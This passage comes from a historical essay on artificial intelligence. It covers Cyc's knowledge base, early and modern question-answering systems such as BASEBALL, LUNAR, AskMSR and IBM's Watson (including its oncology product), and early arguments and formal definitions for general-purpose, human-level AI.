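Speed was a harder problem. CycL can express statements about beliefs, hopes and other statements, which simpler stores of linked facts, such as the knowledge graphs behind search engines, mostly can't. But no one has found a fast general method of reasoning in a language this expressive. The team therefore stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote a specialised program, or module, for each kind of problem. One module works out in advance which things lie inside which others, so it can confirm in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another solves quadratic equations, and a third balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 such modules in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023.

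Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row that reached it had timed out. About ten years before the 2023 paper, the team quietly switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Cyc's development poses a problem for the claim that intelligence needs no new control mechanism. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often wrote another module based on the answer. The staff had wanted to avoid the long series of interviews needed to build expert systems, but they ended up interviewing experts about how they reasoned as well as what they knew.

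### Two objections from the start

In June 1987, McCarthy sent comments on a draft of *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. He liked the paper, but he asked a question about MYCIN that also applied to Cyc. MYCIN had no notion of events happening in time, or of bacteria as living organisms. McCarthy asked whether its builders could add these by writing more rules, or would have to start again with a new set of basic categories. If they had to start again, he wondered, would everyone have to rewrite everything every five years? He guessed that such programs needed a new foundation but that most of MYCIN's rules could be moved onto it.

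McCarthy also described a problem about a horse at a birthday party. Suppose a program has one record about horses and another about children's parties, with nothing to connect them, and someone proposes bringing a horse to give rides. A planner has to work out whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, what happens to the frightened ones, and whether the birthday child gets a special turn. The planner has to combine facts that nobody stored together, and McCarthy thought this clearly required logic or something equivalent.

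McCarthy was largely right about Cyc. It began with "frames", which resemble forms with a blank for each property of an object, but by the end of the 1980s the team had moved to logic. One of Lenat's own reasons for the change was that a fact like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" fits awkwardly into a form about Austin. The team re-entered its knowledge in the new language around 1990, so Cyc needed at least one of the rewrites that McCarthy had worried about.

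The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith raised a more fundamental objection in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He argued that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from broad intuitions about knowledge straight to engineering, skipping the hard questions about what it is to represent something. The sentences in an encyclopaedia mean something only to its readers. Smith thought meaning depends on use, circumstances and taking part in the world, and he saw no reason why a larger store of sentences would provide any of this.

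Contexts were a partial answer. Cyc could create a temporary context for a single moment in a conversation, so that "now" and "he" had definite meanings. Lenat disagreed about the need to take part in the world. He held that a machine can understand things without a body, and that a body would not give it understanding. He and Feigenbaum also thought that researchers should settle such disputes by building large systems and seeing what happened. That is a reasonable way to answer a philosopher, but it makes the case for Cyc depend heavily on its results.

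### Forecasts and outcome

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About 150 person-years to enter the encyclopaedia articles, with the knowledge base built within a decade | By 1995, about 100 person-years and a million assertions, but no independent learning |
| 1989–90 | Enough common sense to learn mainly by reading by 1995; by about 2000, nobody would consider owning a computer without Cyc | Neither happened |
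| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years | In 2006, a system using Cyc translated English into CycL correctly about half the time |

In 1995 Lenat could fairly claim to have done most of the data entry he had promised, but he had been wrong about its effect. As late as 2023, the staff still checked every new assertion by hand before adding it to the knowledge base.

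Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The price was not outrageous, at a little under $7 per rule over forty years. But the knowledge was entered so that it would begin to grow by itself, and it never did.

Secrecy, which Liu also criticised, may explain some of the missing evidence. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in 1995, published little and never released the full system. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to hand-written knowledge, complained in 2015 that no one had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, so outsiders could hardly tell what it had achieved. But a program that had taught itself by reading would have been easy to demonstrate and very profitable to sell. The lack of such a demonstration after so many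 years is fairly strong evidence that Cyc could not teach itself this way.

In *The Voice of the Turtle* (2008), Lenat gave a different explanation for the slow progress of AI as a whole, blaming a weakness for shortcuts. He thought that programs that seemed to learn were mostly using knowledge their builders had put into them, and that they stopped once they had used it up. One program "discovered" Kepler's laws of planetary motion in a few hours of computing, but only because its author had given it just the relevant figures, which Kepler had spent years identifying.

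This account fits AM and EURISKO, as Lenat knew well, but it doesn't explain what happened to Cyc. Cyc's builders had rejected the shortcut and spent more than twenty years on the hard work he recommended.

### What customers bought

Cycorp stayed in business, with much of its early revenue coming from the US government. Its best-documented customer is the Cleveland Clinic. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for finding patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a pericardial window is a heart operation), and the program was meant to list candidates with the reasons for choosing each one.

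Lenat later said that the Cleveland work had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already in its knowledge base. This is the best evidence for his plan, because it suggests that general knowledge entered once can be reused in a specialised field. But the figure is Lenat's own, and it doesn't show how well an ordinary medical database with a good vocabulary would have done. In published accounts of the system, doctors typed restricted phrases and then clicked on the interpretation they meant, so they did part of the understanding themselves.

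In another project with the clinic, researchers had found statistical links between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases, but most of the links were probably noise. Cyc searched for a chain of biological causes that could explain each link. A chain from a mutation to early osteoporosis, for instance, might imply that the patient also had slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the records. Lenat and Marcus reported no success rate, but this is a good use of a program that can show its reasoning.

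An expert system or a well-organised database might do all of these things. Some former employees, writing anonymously online, doubted that common sense contributed much to the commercial projects and suspected that their colleagues had hand-built most of the answers for each client. Their claims are hard to check, but they fit how the team added its modules.

### Cyc beside the language models

In 2023, the last year of his life, Lenat wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* with Marcus, who had become a prominent critic of language models. They listed sixteen abilities that people should require of a general AI before trusting it where mistakes are costly. These include:

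- explaining an answer down to the source of each fact;
- reasoning by deduction, induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation;
- handling "every" and "some", and nested beliefs such as what one government thinks another intends;
- revising earlier conclusions, weighing arguments and keeping contexts apart;
- knowing the limits of its own knowledge.

The rest include ethics, speed, the ability to model other people's minds, and broad knowledge. Lenat and Marcus thought that the language models of the time struggled with most of the list. ChatGPT had given a doctor a convincing reference to a journal article that did not exist. Lenat and Marcus got an answer from it that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then another that there was no way to know whether he dies during it.

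They also acknowledged that Cyc often lacked broad or deep enough knowledge, was often too slow, and understood English less well than a chatbot. So they proposed combining Cyc with a language model. Cyc could check the language model's claims or generate millions of true but unwritten statements for it to train on, and the language model could translate English into CycL. They had tried this kind of translation with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked impressive at first, but the team then noticed that the translation had the date, not the person, touching the object.

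This proposal weakened the case for Lenat's plan more than its authors acknowledged. The plan depended on the belief that a program needs hand-written common sense before it can handle ordinary language. By 2023, Cyc had more hand-written common sense than any other program, yet the proposal was to improve its English using programs that had learned from text without any.

Lenat and Marcus never proposed a test for scoring either kind of system, so how much of the list still holds in 2026 is partly a matter of judgement. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) took up the sixteen, added two more and found that language models were still untrustworthy and brittle, but the models have changed a great deal since mid-2025. The criticism of their deduction is the most outdated. The best models now work through long mathematical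 arguments, so a mistake about Romeo in 2023 is weak evidence about what they can do.

The demand for explanations has held up better. A language model can write out its reasoning and link to sources, but the reasoning it writes may not match the process that produced the answer. Cyc's trace records the steps the program actually took. A hospital or court that needs to audit a decision still has good reason to want such a record, provided someone has entered the relevant knowledge.

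A group of more than thirty researchers, including former Cyc staff, wants to try again without the secrecy. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), they wrote that the old goal of a comprehensive, general-purpose knowledge resource "still persists in AI". They want a community to build it instead of a single company.

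## The case for machines that answer questions

From about 1960, other researchers had much more modest goals for their machines than Cyc's builders later would. They believed that a useful assistant only has to understand a question and find the answer, which someone has usually already written down in a table or text. The person still decides what to ask and what to do with the answer.

A program that finds existing answers avoids much of the work that MYCIN and Cyc required, because nobody has to interview specialists or write down common-sense facts, such as that animals have heads. But the answer has to be in a source the program can access, in a form it can recognise.

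### Questions put to a table

BASEBALL, a program written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and published in 1961, answered questions in English about one season of American League games. It stored the date, place, teams and scores of every game. In *Baseball*, Green, Wolf and colleagues presented the program as a first step towards letting executives, military commanders and scientists question a computer directly.

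The user supplied a question on punched cards. The program looked up each word in a dictionary, worked out the phrases and reduced the question to a "specification list" of known facts and blanks. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became:

- Place = ?
- Team = Red Sox
- Month = July
- Day = 7

The program then searched for games that matched the list and printed whatever filled the blank. Some questions took more than one pass. For "On how many days in July did eight teams play?", it first listed and counted the teams that played on each day, then counted the days with eight teams. The program printed its answers as outlines rather than sentences, or printed NO DATA if nothing matched.

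BASEBALL accepted only questions with a single clause. Green and colleagues, who built it, ruled out *and*, *or* and *not*, words such as *most* and *highest*, and anything that depended on a sequence, such as whether the Red Sox ever won six games in a row. They thought they could remove most of these limits, but ambiguity worried them more. They knew of five meanings for "Did the Red Sox win most of their games in July?" As a partial safeguard, the program printed its specification list so that users could check whether it had misinterpreted the question.

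Ten years later, William Woods and his colleagues built LUNAR for NASA so that geologists could consult the agency's analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. The main table had 13,000 entries. A geologist could ask "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?" without knowing NASA's codes for aluminium or that type of rock. LUNAR translated the sentence into a short, disposable program that found the right samples, collected their aluminium measurements and averaged them.

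Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, reported that LUNAR answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly at a demonstration in 1971. Twelve per cent failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and only 10 per cent because of serious problems with grammar or meaning. People phrased their questions as they liked, but they had to ask about the contents of the database, and LUNAR could not yet handle comparisons. It never went into regular use, so the 78 per cent doesn't show how often working geologists would have asked questions about things not in the database.

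### Labels for the web

In December 1993 Boris Katz of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory connected a question-answering program called START to the World Wide Web. Katz reported in *From Sentence Processing to Information Access on the World Wide Web* that START answered millions of questions over the next seven years.

START could use information that wasn't in a table because it relied on annotations, which are English sentences that people write to describe a piece of content. According to MIT InfoLab, which develops START, the program retrieves a piece of content when its annotation matches the question. If someone annotates a map with "The Nile flows through Egypt", the question "Which river flows through Egypt?" matches the annotation, and START returns the map without having to interpret it.

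A companion program later let START use some websites as if they were tables. To find out whom Abraham Lincoln married, the system picked out an object (Lincoln) and a property (spouse), chose a site that covered presidents, and extracted "Mary Todd" from the right page.

Writing a label takes much less work than writing rules for a subject, but START could only return content that someone had labelled or sites they had connected. The web was growing far faster than a small group could annotate it.

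### A public test

Researchers could now build programs that answered questions, but they had no common way to compare them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provided one in 1999 by adding a question-answering track to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Research groups received the same questions and large collection of documents, and their programs had to return short pieces of text containing the answers.

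According to NIST's *Overview* of that first track, the most accurate systems found a correct response to more than two-thirds of the questions. Programs that did little more than match words performed adequately when a response could be as long as a paragraph, but struggled when the limit was about 50 characters, because they had to identify the answer itself and not just a passage containing it.

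Most TREC questions could be answered with a single fact. In 2001, 70 per cent of the systems could answer "Where is Perth?", but none could explain the difference between AM and FM radio stations. A good score was therefore evidence that a program could find names, dates and places, but much weaker evidence that it could help someone understand a subject.

### AskMSR counts the web

While most TREC entrants tried to improve their analysis of language, a team at Microsoft Research tried using more text. *Data-Intensive Question Answering* (Brill, Lin and colleagues, 2001) starts its argument from the size of the collection. TREC had fewer than a million documents, and perhaps only one of them would answer a given question, in an awkward form. Search engines covered more than two billion pages, and someone had probably written "John Wilkes Booth killed Abraham Lincoln" on one of them.

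The team's program, AskMSR, worked in four steps:

1. It rewrote the question as fragments of a likely answer. "When was the paper clip invented?" became "the paper clip was invented". It also tried looser versions, down to a plain list of the important words, and sent them all to Google.
2. It collected every phrase of one to three words from the page summaries that came back. A phrase earned points for each summary it appeared in, with more points for an exact rewrite than for a loose one.
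3. It adjusted the scores with about fifteen handwritten filters. After "how many", for example, it preferred numbers.
4. It joined overlapping fragments, so that "A B C" and "B C D" became "A B C D".

In one of the team's examples, a summary that was an exact rewrite was worth 5 points and one that was a list of words was worth 1. A phrase that appeared in three exact rewrites and four lists would score 3 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 19 before filtering.

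Repetition could help even if no page stated the answer plainly. Banko, Brill and colleagues (2002), in *AskMSR*, imagined asking how many times Bjorn Borg won Wimbledon and finding only four jumbled sentences that contained his name, the tournament and a number. Three contained 5 and one contained 37, so 5 was the best guess.

The team put together its TREC entry in two weeks and came sixth under the more lenient scoring. For 40 per cent of the questions, none of AskMSR's five guesses was correct, and this rose to 49 per cent when each answer also needed a supporting document from TREC's own collection. Some mistakes were easy to explain. When asked who governed Alaska, AskMSR named the governor in 2001, but TREC's older documents named the governor in 1989. It also placed the Catskill Mountains in "Regional York State" because it discarded common words, including "New".

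An improved version of AskMSR found an answer to 61 per cent of 500 earlier TREC questions. In *An Analysis of the AskMSR Question-Answering System*, Brill, Dumais and Banko then removed its parts one at a time. Removing the filters had the largest single effect, lowering a score based on the rank of the first correct answer by 18 per cent. Removing all knowledge of language lowered the score by a third, but even then only one comparable entry from that year's contest had been more accurate. Most of the system's performance came from counting, although a few handwritten rules added a lot.

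Counting can also repeat a popular mistake. A program searching the web might find "John Glenn was the first American in space" on a page that lists common misconceptions. Brill and colleagues recognised that a wrong answer is often worse than none, so they looked for ways to predict when AskMSR would fail. Clues in the question's wording didn't reliably predict failure on new questions. AskMSR's score for its top answer worked better, but the score's correlation with correctness was only 0.36.

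*Web-based Question Answering* (2015) repeated the experiment and found that better search engines and a larger web had made the rewriting step unnecessary, but that closer analysis of the question and the retrieved text still mattered.

### How Watson chose an answer

IBM wanted a public challenge to follow Deep Blue, its chess computer, and chose *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. The show's clues cover almost any subject and often involve puns or puzzles. Three contestants compete to buzz in first, and a wrong reply costs money. A program therefore had to find an answer in about three seconds and judge whether it was good enough to risk.

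IBM's existing program, PIQUANT, had ranked among the best at TREC after six years of work by four people. After researchers spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13 per cent of the clues right, and they eventually replaced nearly all of it. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes the new design, DeepQA. It used more than a hundred techniques, including some similar to LUNAR's grammar and others similar to AskMSR's word matching, and no single technique determined an answer.

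Before a game, the team loaded Watson with encyclopaedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. A program added useful passages from related web pages, but Watson had no web access during play. It then handled each clue as follows:

1. **Question analysis.** Watson parsed the clue and looked for the word that names the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. It also considered splitting the clue into parts. To find the northernmost of the countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, it would first find the countries and then compare them.
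2. **Search.** Several search engines and databases looked for anything that might contain the answer.
3. **Candidate answers.** Watson extracted several hundred possibilities from the results. The correct answer was among the top 250 for about 85 per cent of clues. For the rest, no later step could rescue it.
4. **A quick filter.** Cheap tests reduced the list to about a hundred.
5. **Evidence scoring.** Watson searched again for each candidate together with the words of the clue. More than fifty scoring programs then rated the evidence.
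6. **Merging and ranking.** Watson combined different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", then turned each candidate's scores into one estimate of its chance of being right.

The clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" shows why Watson needed many scorers. One retrieved passage reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Scorers that match words or sequences give Ford and Nixon nearly the same rating. A scorer that compares grammatical roles rates Nixon higher, because the answer is the person who received the pardon. For another clue, about a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a date check rules out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and leaves Cervantes.

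The answer to another clue was the country that shares Chile's longest land border. Bolivia had the highest simple search scores because newspapers often wrote about its border dispute with Chile. AskMSR's counting method would be vulnerable to the same error. Watson chose Argentina because geographical evidence and more reliable sources outweighed the frequent mentions of Bolivia.

Nobody had to decide by hand how much each scorer should count. The team ran Watson on past clues with known answers, and a learning program adjusted the weights to predict which candidates were correct. IBM's researchers later described the basic method as logistic regression. In simplified form, with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and learned weights *w*₀ to *w*ₙ, it is

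confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ))

The formula always gives a number between 0 and 1. Watson used different sets of weights for different kinds of clue, because evidence that helps with a factual clue may be useless for a rhyming one.

### When to press the buzzer

Watson normally tried to answer only if its confidence passed a threshold, which depended on the state of the game. With a higher threshold, it attempted fewer clues but got a larger share of them right.

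Suppose a program's best guess is correct for 40 clues out of 100. If its confidence scores are unrelated to whether its guesses are correct, it will be right 40 per cent of the time on average, however few clues it attempts. If the scores rank every correct guess above every wrong one, it can attempt the 50 clues with the highest scores, include all 40 correct answers and be right 80 per cent of the time. More accurate confidence scores can therefore double the program's precision without adding any knowledge.

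The figures below come from Ferrucci and colleagues. "Precision" is the share of attempted clues answered correctly.

| Program or player | Clues attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| PIQUANT, its most confident answers | 5% | 47% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical human winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings during his 74-game winning streak | 62% | 92% |

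The human figures leave out clues that a player knew but lost to a faster opponent, while DeepQA had no competition for the buzzer in these tests. The results show that Watson had reached the level of ordinary winners by 2010, but they don't show that it knew more than Jennings.

The improvement took a core team of about twenty people three years and more than 5,500 experiments, each averaging about 2,000 hours of processor time. An early version needed two hours to answer a question on one processor. Spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores cut this to between three and five seconds.

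### The match

In February 2011, IBM's Watson played a two-game televised Jeopardy! match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful champions. Watson won with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

The margin partly reflected Watson's speed on the buzzer. Watson received each clue as text and, once confident enough, could press the buzzer faster and more consistently than a person. Ferrucci and his team had warned before the match that a couple of games were too few to measure how well a program answers questions. The tests on thousands of clues are better evidence of Watson's ability than the televised score.

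Watson's best-known mistake came in the final round of the first game, when every contestant has to answer. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War. The answer is Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. IBM's researchers explained that Watson had learned to give category titles little weight because they are often misleading. Watson had bet only $947, and its confidence was so low that in an ordinary round it would probably not have buzzed in.

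### Watson in the clinic

IBM had reason to think that DeepQA could move to other subjects. In 2010, the team adapted it to TREC's questions and raised its accuracy from 51 to 67 per cent. Those questions still had short factual answers, whereas Watson for Oncology, IBM's main product for cancer doctors, had to recommend treatments. IBM began working on it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York in 2012.

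DeepQA had learned its weights from thousands of the quiz show's past clues, each with an agreed answer. Cancer treatment has no such answer key, because good doctors may choose different drugs for the same patient and it can take years to learn how well a choice worked. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering therefore trained the program on their own preferences, often using invented patients. It could retrieve articles in support of a treatment, but the recommendation came largely from a small group of specialists, the same bottleneck MYCIN's builders had faced.

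A patient is also harder to describe than a quiz clue. The relevant facts may lie in years of notes full of abbreviations, and the order of those facts matters. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project and shelved it in 2016 without using it to treat patients. The program didn't work with the hospital's new records system. University auditors criticised how the hospital managed the contracts but did not judge the quality of the program's advice.

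Agreement among sources is also a less reliable sign of a correct answer in medicine than in trivia, because a single new trial can overturn hundreds of older articles. Watson could skip 30 per cent of the clues on a quiz show, but a patient with cancer still needs a decision, and doctors most want help with the hard cases.

Studies of Watson for Oncology mostly measured agreement with doctors. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, its advice on 638 breast cancers agreed with the hospital's experts 93 per cent of the time, counting both the treatments it recommended and those it listed as worth considering. For 656 colon cancer patients in South Korea, its recommended treatment matched the doctors' choice in only 49 per cent of cases. Korean doctors had their own guidelines and insurance rules, so a mismatch didn't always mean that the program was wrong. Agreement didn't show that the program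 was useful either, since a doctor gains little from advice that repeats a decision already made.

In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In one example, a hypothetical lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the program suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. STAT found no report of harm to a real patient. IBM later withdrew the product and in 2022 agreed to sell much of its health business.

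### Answers in the pocket

Meanwhile, other companies were selling or giving away simpler answer engines. Most of them returned to BASEBALL's approach, with much larger tables.

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram launched Wolfram Alpha in 2009. His staff collected and checked data on subjects such as countries, chemicals and planets, and connected it to software that could calculate. Users could type an integral, or ask for the population of France divided by that of Italy, and get an answer that might not appear on any web page. This was an advantage over AskMSR, which could only find what someone had already written.

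Siri grew out of CALO, a more ambitious project that the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2003 to 2008. Its goal was to build an office assistant that would learn from its user's email, meetings and habits. SRI International, a research institute in California, coordinated several hundred researchers and founded a company in 2007 to turn some of the ideas into a product. The company released Siri as an iPhone app in early 2010, and Apple bought the company a few weeks later.

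The original Siri was much narrower than CALO. For each task it supported, it had a template of details to fill in. A request for a table for two at an Italian restaurant tonight supplied the party size, cuisine and time, which Siri passed to a booking service. The template resembled BASEBALL's specification list, but Siri could act on the details it collected. Apple's 2011 version sent texts and set reminders, referred many factual questions to Wolfram Alpha, and offered a web search when nothing else fitted.

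Google added its Knowledge Graph to search in 2012. The graph stored facts as links between people, places and other things, such as *Marie Curie – spouse – Pierre Curie*, and at launch it held more than 3.5 billion facts about 500 million of them. A search for Marie Curie now showed a panel with her dates, family and discoveries beside the usual list of pages.

Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search team, watched *Star Trek* as a boy in India. He said in 2013 that search was destined to become the ship's computer from that series, and that Google was building it. The crew of the *Enterprise* ask the computer questions aloud and it answers, whatever the subject.

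A table of facts could supply only part of that. Its schema, the list of kinds of things and relations it can store, determines which questions it can answer. It can answer "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" by looking up the value of one property. Adding more facts wouldn't let it answer "Why did the Roman Empire fall?" or "Should I repair this car or sell it?", because each answer is an argument that depends on evidence or on the user's circumstances.

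Even when a question suited a database, the answer was often missing. Google researchers reported in *Knowledge Vault* (2014) that Freebase, a public database that had supplied much of the Knowledge Graph, had no place of birth for 71 per cent of the people in it.

IBM's researchers had already measured how much such tables could help. In a sample of 20,000 *Jeopardy!* clues they found 2,500 types of answer, and the 200 most common covered less than half the clues. Recognising the most frequent Freebase relations could help with at most 25 per cent of clues, and Watson could answer fewer than 2 per cent by database lookup alone.

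Those figures probably understate how useful tables are in everyday search. Quiz writers try not to repeat themselves, but millions of people ask about the same actors, cities and weather. A company can serve many of them by covering the most popular questions well, and Google could still show a list of web pages for everything else. Readers had to work out the answer from those pages themselves until language models began to write it for them. Singhal's computer would have needed to work out answers on any subject, and Google's co-founder Larry Page had long held that a perfect search engine would be artificial intelligence.

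## The case for general-purpose intelligence

Page described the perfect search engine as artificial intelligence, a goal that most AI researchers had put aside. Between about 1995 and 2005, several of the field's early leaders complained that their colleagues had settled for programs that could each do one thing well.

### A field full of specialists

Marvin Minsky, who helped write the Dartmouth proposal and co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, told an interviewer around 1997 that AI had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Brian Hayes quoted the remark in *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012). In Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense*, Minsky recalled that by 1980 there were thousands of specialised programs, none of which could do what a typical five-year-old can. He guessed that a hundred thousand people were writing such programs,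 but he had found only about a dozen working on everyday common sense.

Minsky (2000) argued in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* that the standard way of writing a program produces one that can solve only one kind of problem and gets stuck when its one method fails. Programmers sensibly look for the best way to represent the problem, the best way to represent the knowledge it needs, and the best procedure for solving problems of that kind. Minsky thought people instead keep several descriptions of the same thing and switch between them. For example, a child knows that a string can tie up a parcel or fly a balloon, that it can pull but not push, and that stealing it will annoy its owner.

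In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, drafted in the 1990s and published in 2007, McCarthy objected to how researchers divided work between people and machines. He wrote that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many researchers to redefine AI, leaving to humans some of the work that a human-level program would have to do itself. Licklider had recommended a similar division for the "interim", but McCarthy thought it could prevent researchers from ever reaching human-level AI.

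McCarthy was most concerned about who decides which facts matter. He illustrated this with an exam question about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom. A student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. A program given only facts about air pressure can't grade those answers, and nobody can list in advance every fact it might need. McCarthy thought that in almost all experimental AI up to then, a person had decided which facts were relevant before the program ran.

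Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had directed work on the early mobile robot Shakey, was more sympathetic to the people who had left. His *Routes to the Summit* compared human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain. The climbers' equipment was so useful that many of them went into "green valleys" to work on problems in biology, business and defence.

Minsky said in a 2003 speech that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", according to The Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003). Other researchers disagreed, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. He told the reporter who covered the speech that the previous 15 years had been a very exciting time, according to a passage copied on Slashdot (2003).

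Hayes gave some evidence for Russell's side. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM began writing a draughts program that learned from its wins and losses, partly to find out how learning works. Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer's team began in 1989, relied on fast search and a table of the roughly 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces. Chinook became champion in 1994, after its human opponent withdrew because of illness. By 2007 the team had proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Hayes pointed out that similar brute-force methods had worked well in other fields, while imitating human thought had so far been less successful.

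This is good evidence that specialising works for a problem someone has already chosen. Minsky and McCarthy could accept that, but they doubted that solving thousands of such problems would lead to a machine that could deal with a new one.

### A machine that could learn any job

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nilsson argued that machines with human-level intelligence would be able to do most of the work that people do for pay. He therefore proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably.

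Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs from an American list of more than 1,500. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that nobody could ever automate them all. "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" he replied. "After all, humans do all of those things."

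Nilsson argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the jobs in the test, rather than a separate program for each job, which could also pass. Such a system would start with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn. This was close to Turing's child machine, with its education measured by the paid work it could do.

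The labor needed to build special-purpose systems is one reason to prefer teaching a general-purpose one. Watson took its core team about 60 person-years. At that rate, building a system for each of 1,500 jobs would take 90,000 person-years. Reusing parts would reduce the total, but the jobs would keep changing, as Digital's products did while its staff maintained XCON.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted Nilsson's goal and made a similar point about Watson. Moving Watson's technology to insurance or call centres would take substantial reprogramming, and people would have to score new data for it. The paper compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task.

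A collection of specialist programs would also have gaps. A receptionist may have to deal with a lost child, a fire alarm and an angry visitor in the same morning. Even with a program for each of these, something would have to decide which one to use, combine their advice and cope when none of them fitted. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides for a Stanford class, Nilsson (2008) listed what AI could already do, including game playing, speech recognition and expert judgement, and asked whether some combination of these skills would add up to human-level AI. He left the question open but noted that little work was aimed at human-level AI itself.

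The slides also quote Turing on an earlier success of general-purpose design. With a universal computer, engineers no longer had to build a different machine for each job, because "the office work of 'programming'" replaced that engineering. Nilsson's proposal would go further and replace much of the programming with teaching.

Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, still saw a use for specialised programs. He predicted that general programs would use them as tools, much as people do. A general program wouldn't have to play chess well if it could run a chess program and understand when to do so.

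The employment test also has a problem. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, considered giving machines a vocational exam for each job on a long list, but acknowledged that probably no single human could pass them all. Nilsson's emphasis on education offers a reply, which is that a person can learn any one of many jobs, and the machine needs the same ability.

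The score also depends on which jobs count. At least eight of Nilsson's 22 jobs are mainly manual, so a program without a body could do at most 14, or 64 per cent, however intelligent it was. Counting workers instead of job titles would give a different score.

### How the goal got its name

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Gubrud was warning about the dangers of an arms race, and few AI researchers noticed the term.

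The term "artificial general intelligence" reappeared independently a few years later. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a book about the field's original ambition and wanted a better title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested *Artificial General Intelligence*. The book came out in 2007, and by then a small group of researchers was using the name to distinguish their work from what they called "narrow AI".

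In the same year Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to make the idea precise. In *Universal Intelligence*, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula scores an agent π by adding up its performance in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−*K*(μ) × *V*(π, μ)

Here *V* is the agent's expected reward in an environment, from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones.

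Suppose there were only three environments, with *K* equal to 2, 3 and 3, and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A specialist that scored 1 in the last environment and 0 in the others would score 0.125 overall. An agent that scored 0.6 in all three would score 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 overall, even though the specialist would beat it in the last environment. The formula thus gives a precise meaning to preferring generality, but nobody can use it directly as a test, because no program can compute *K* in every case.

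Other people suggested more practical standards, including two that MIRI's article discusses beside Nilsson's.

| Standard | What the machine must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee test, from a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak | Enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee | Covers a single task |
| Robot college student (Goertzel) | Enrol at a university, take classes and earn a degree | Leaves out most practical work |
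| Employment test (Nilsson) | Do the jobs people do for pay | Score depends on how one counts jobs |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Achieve goals across all computable environments | Nobody can calculate the score exactly |
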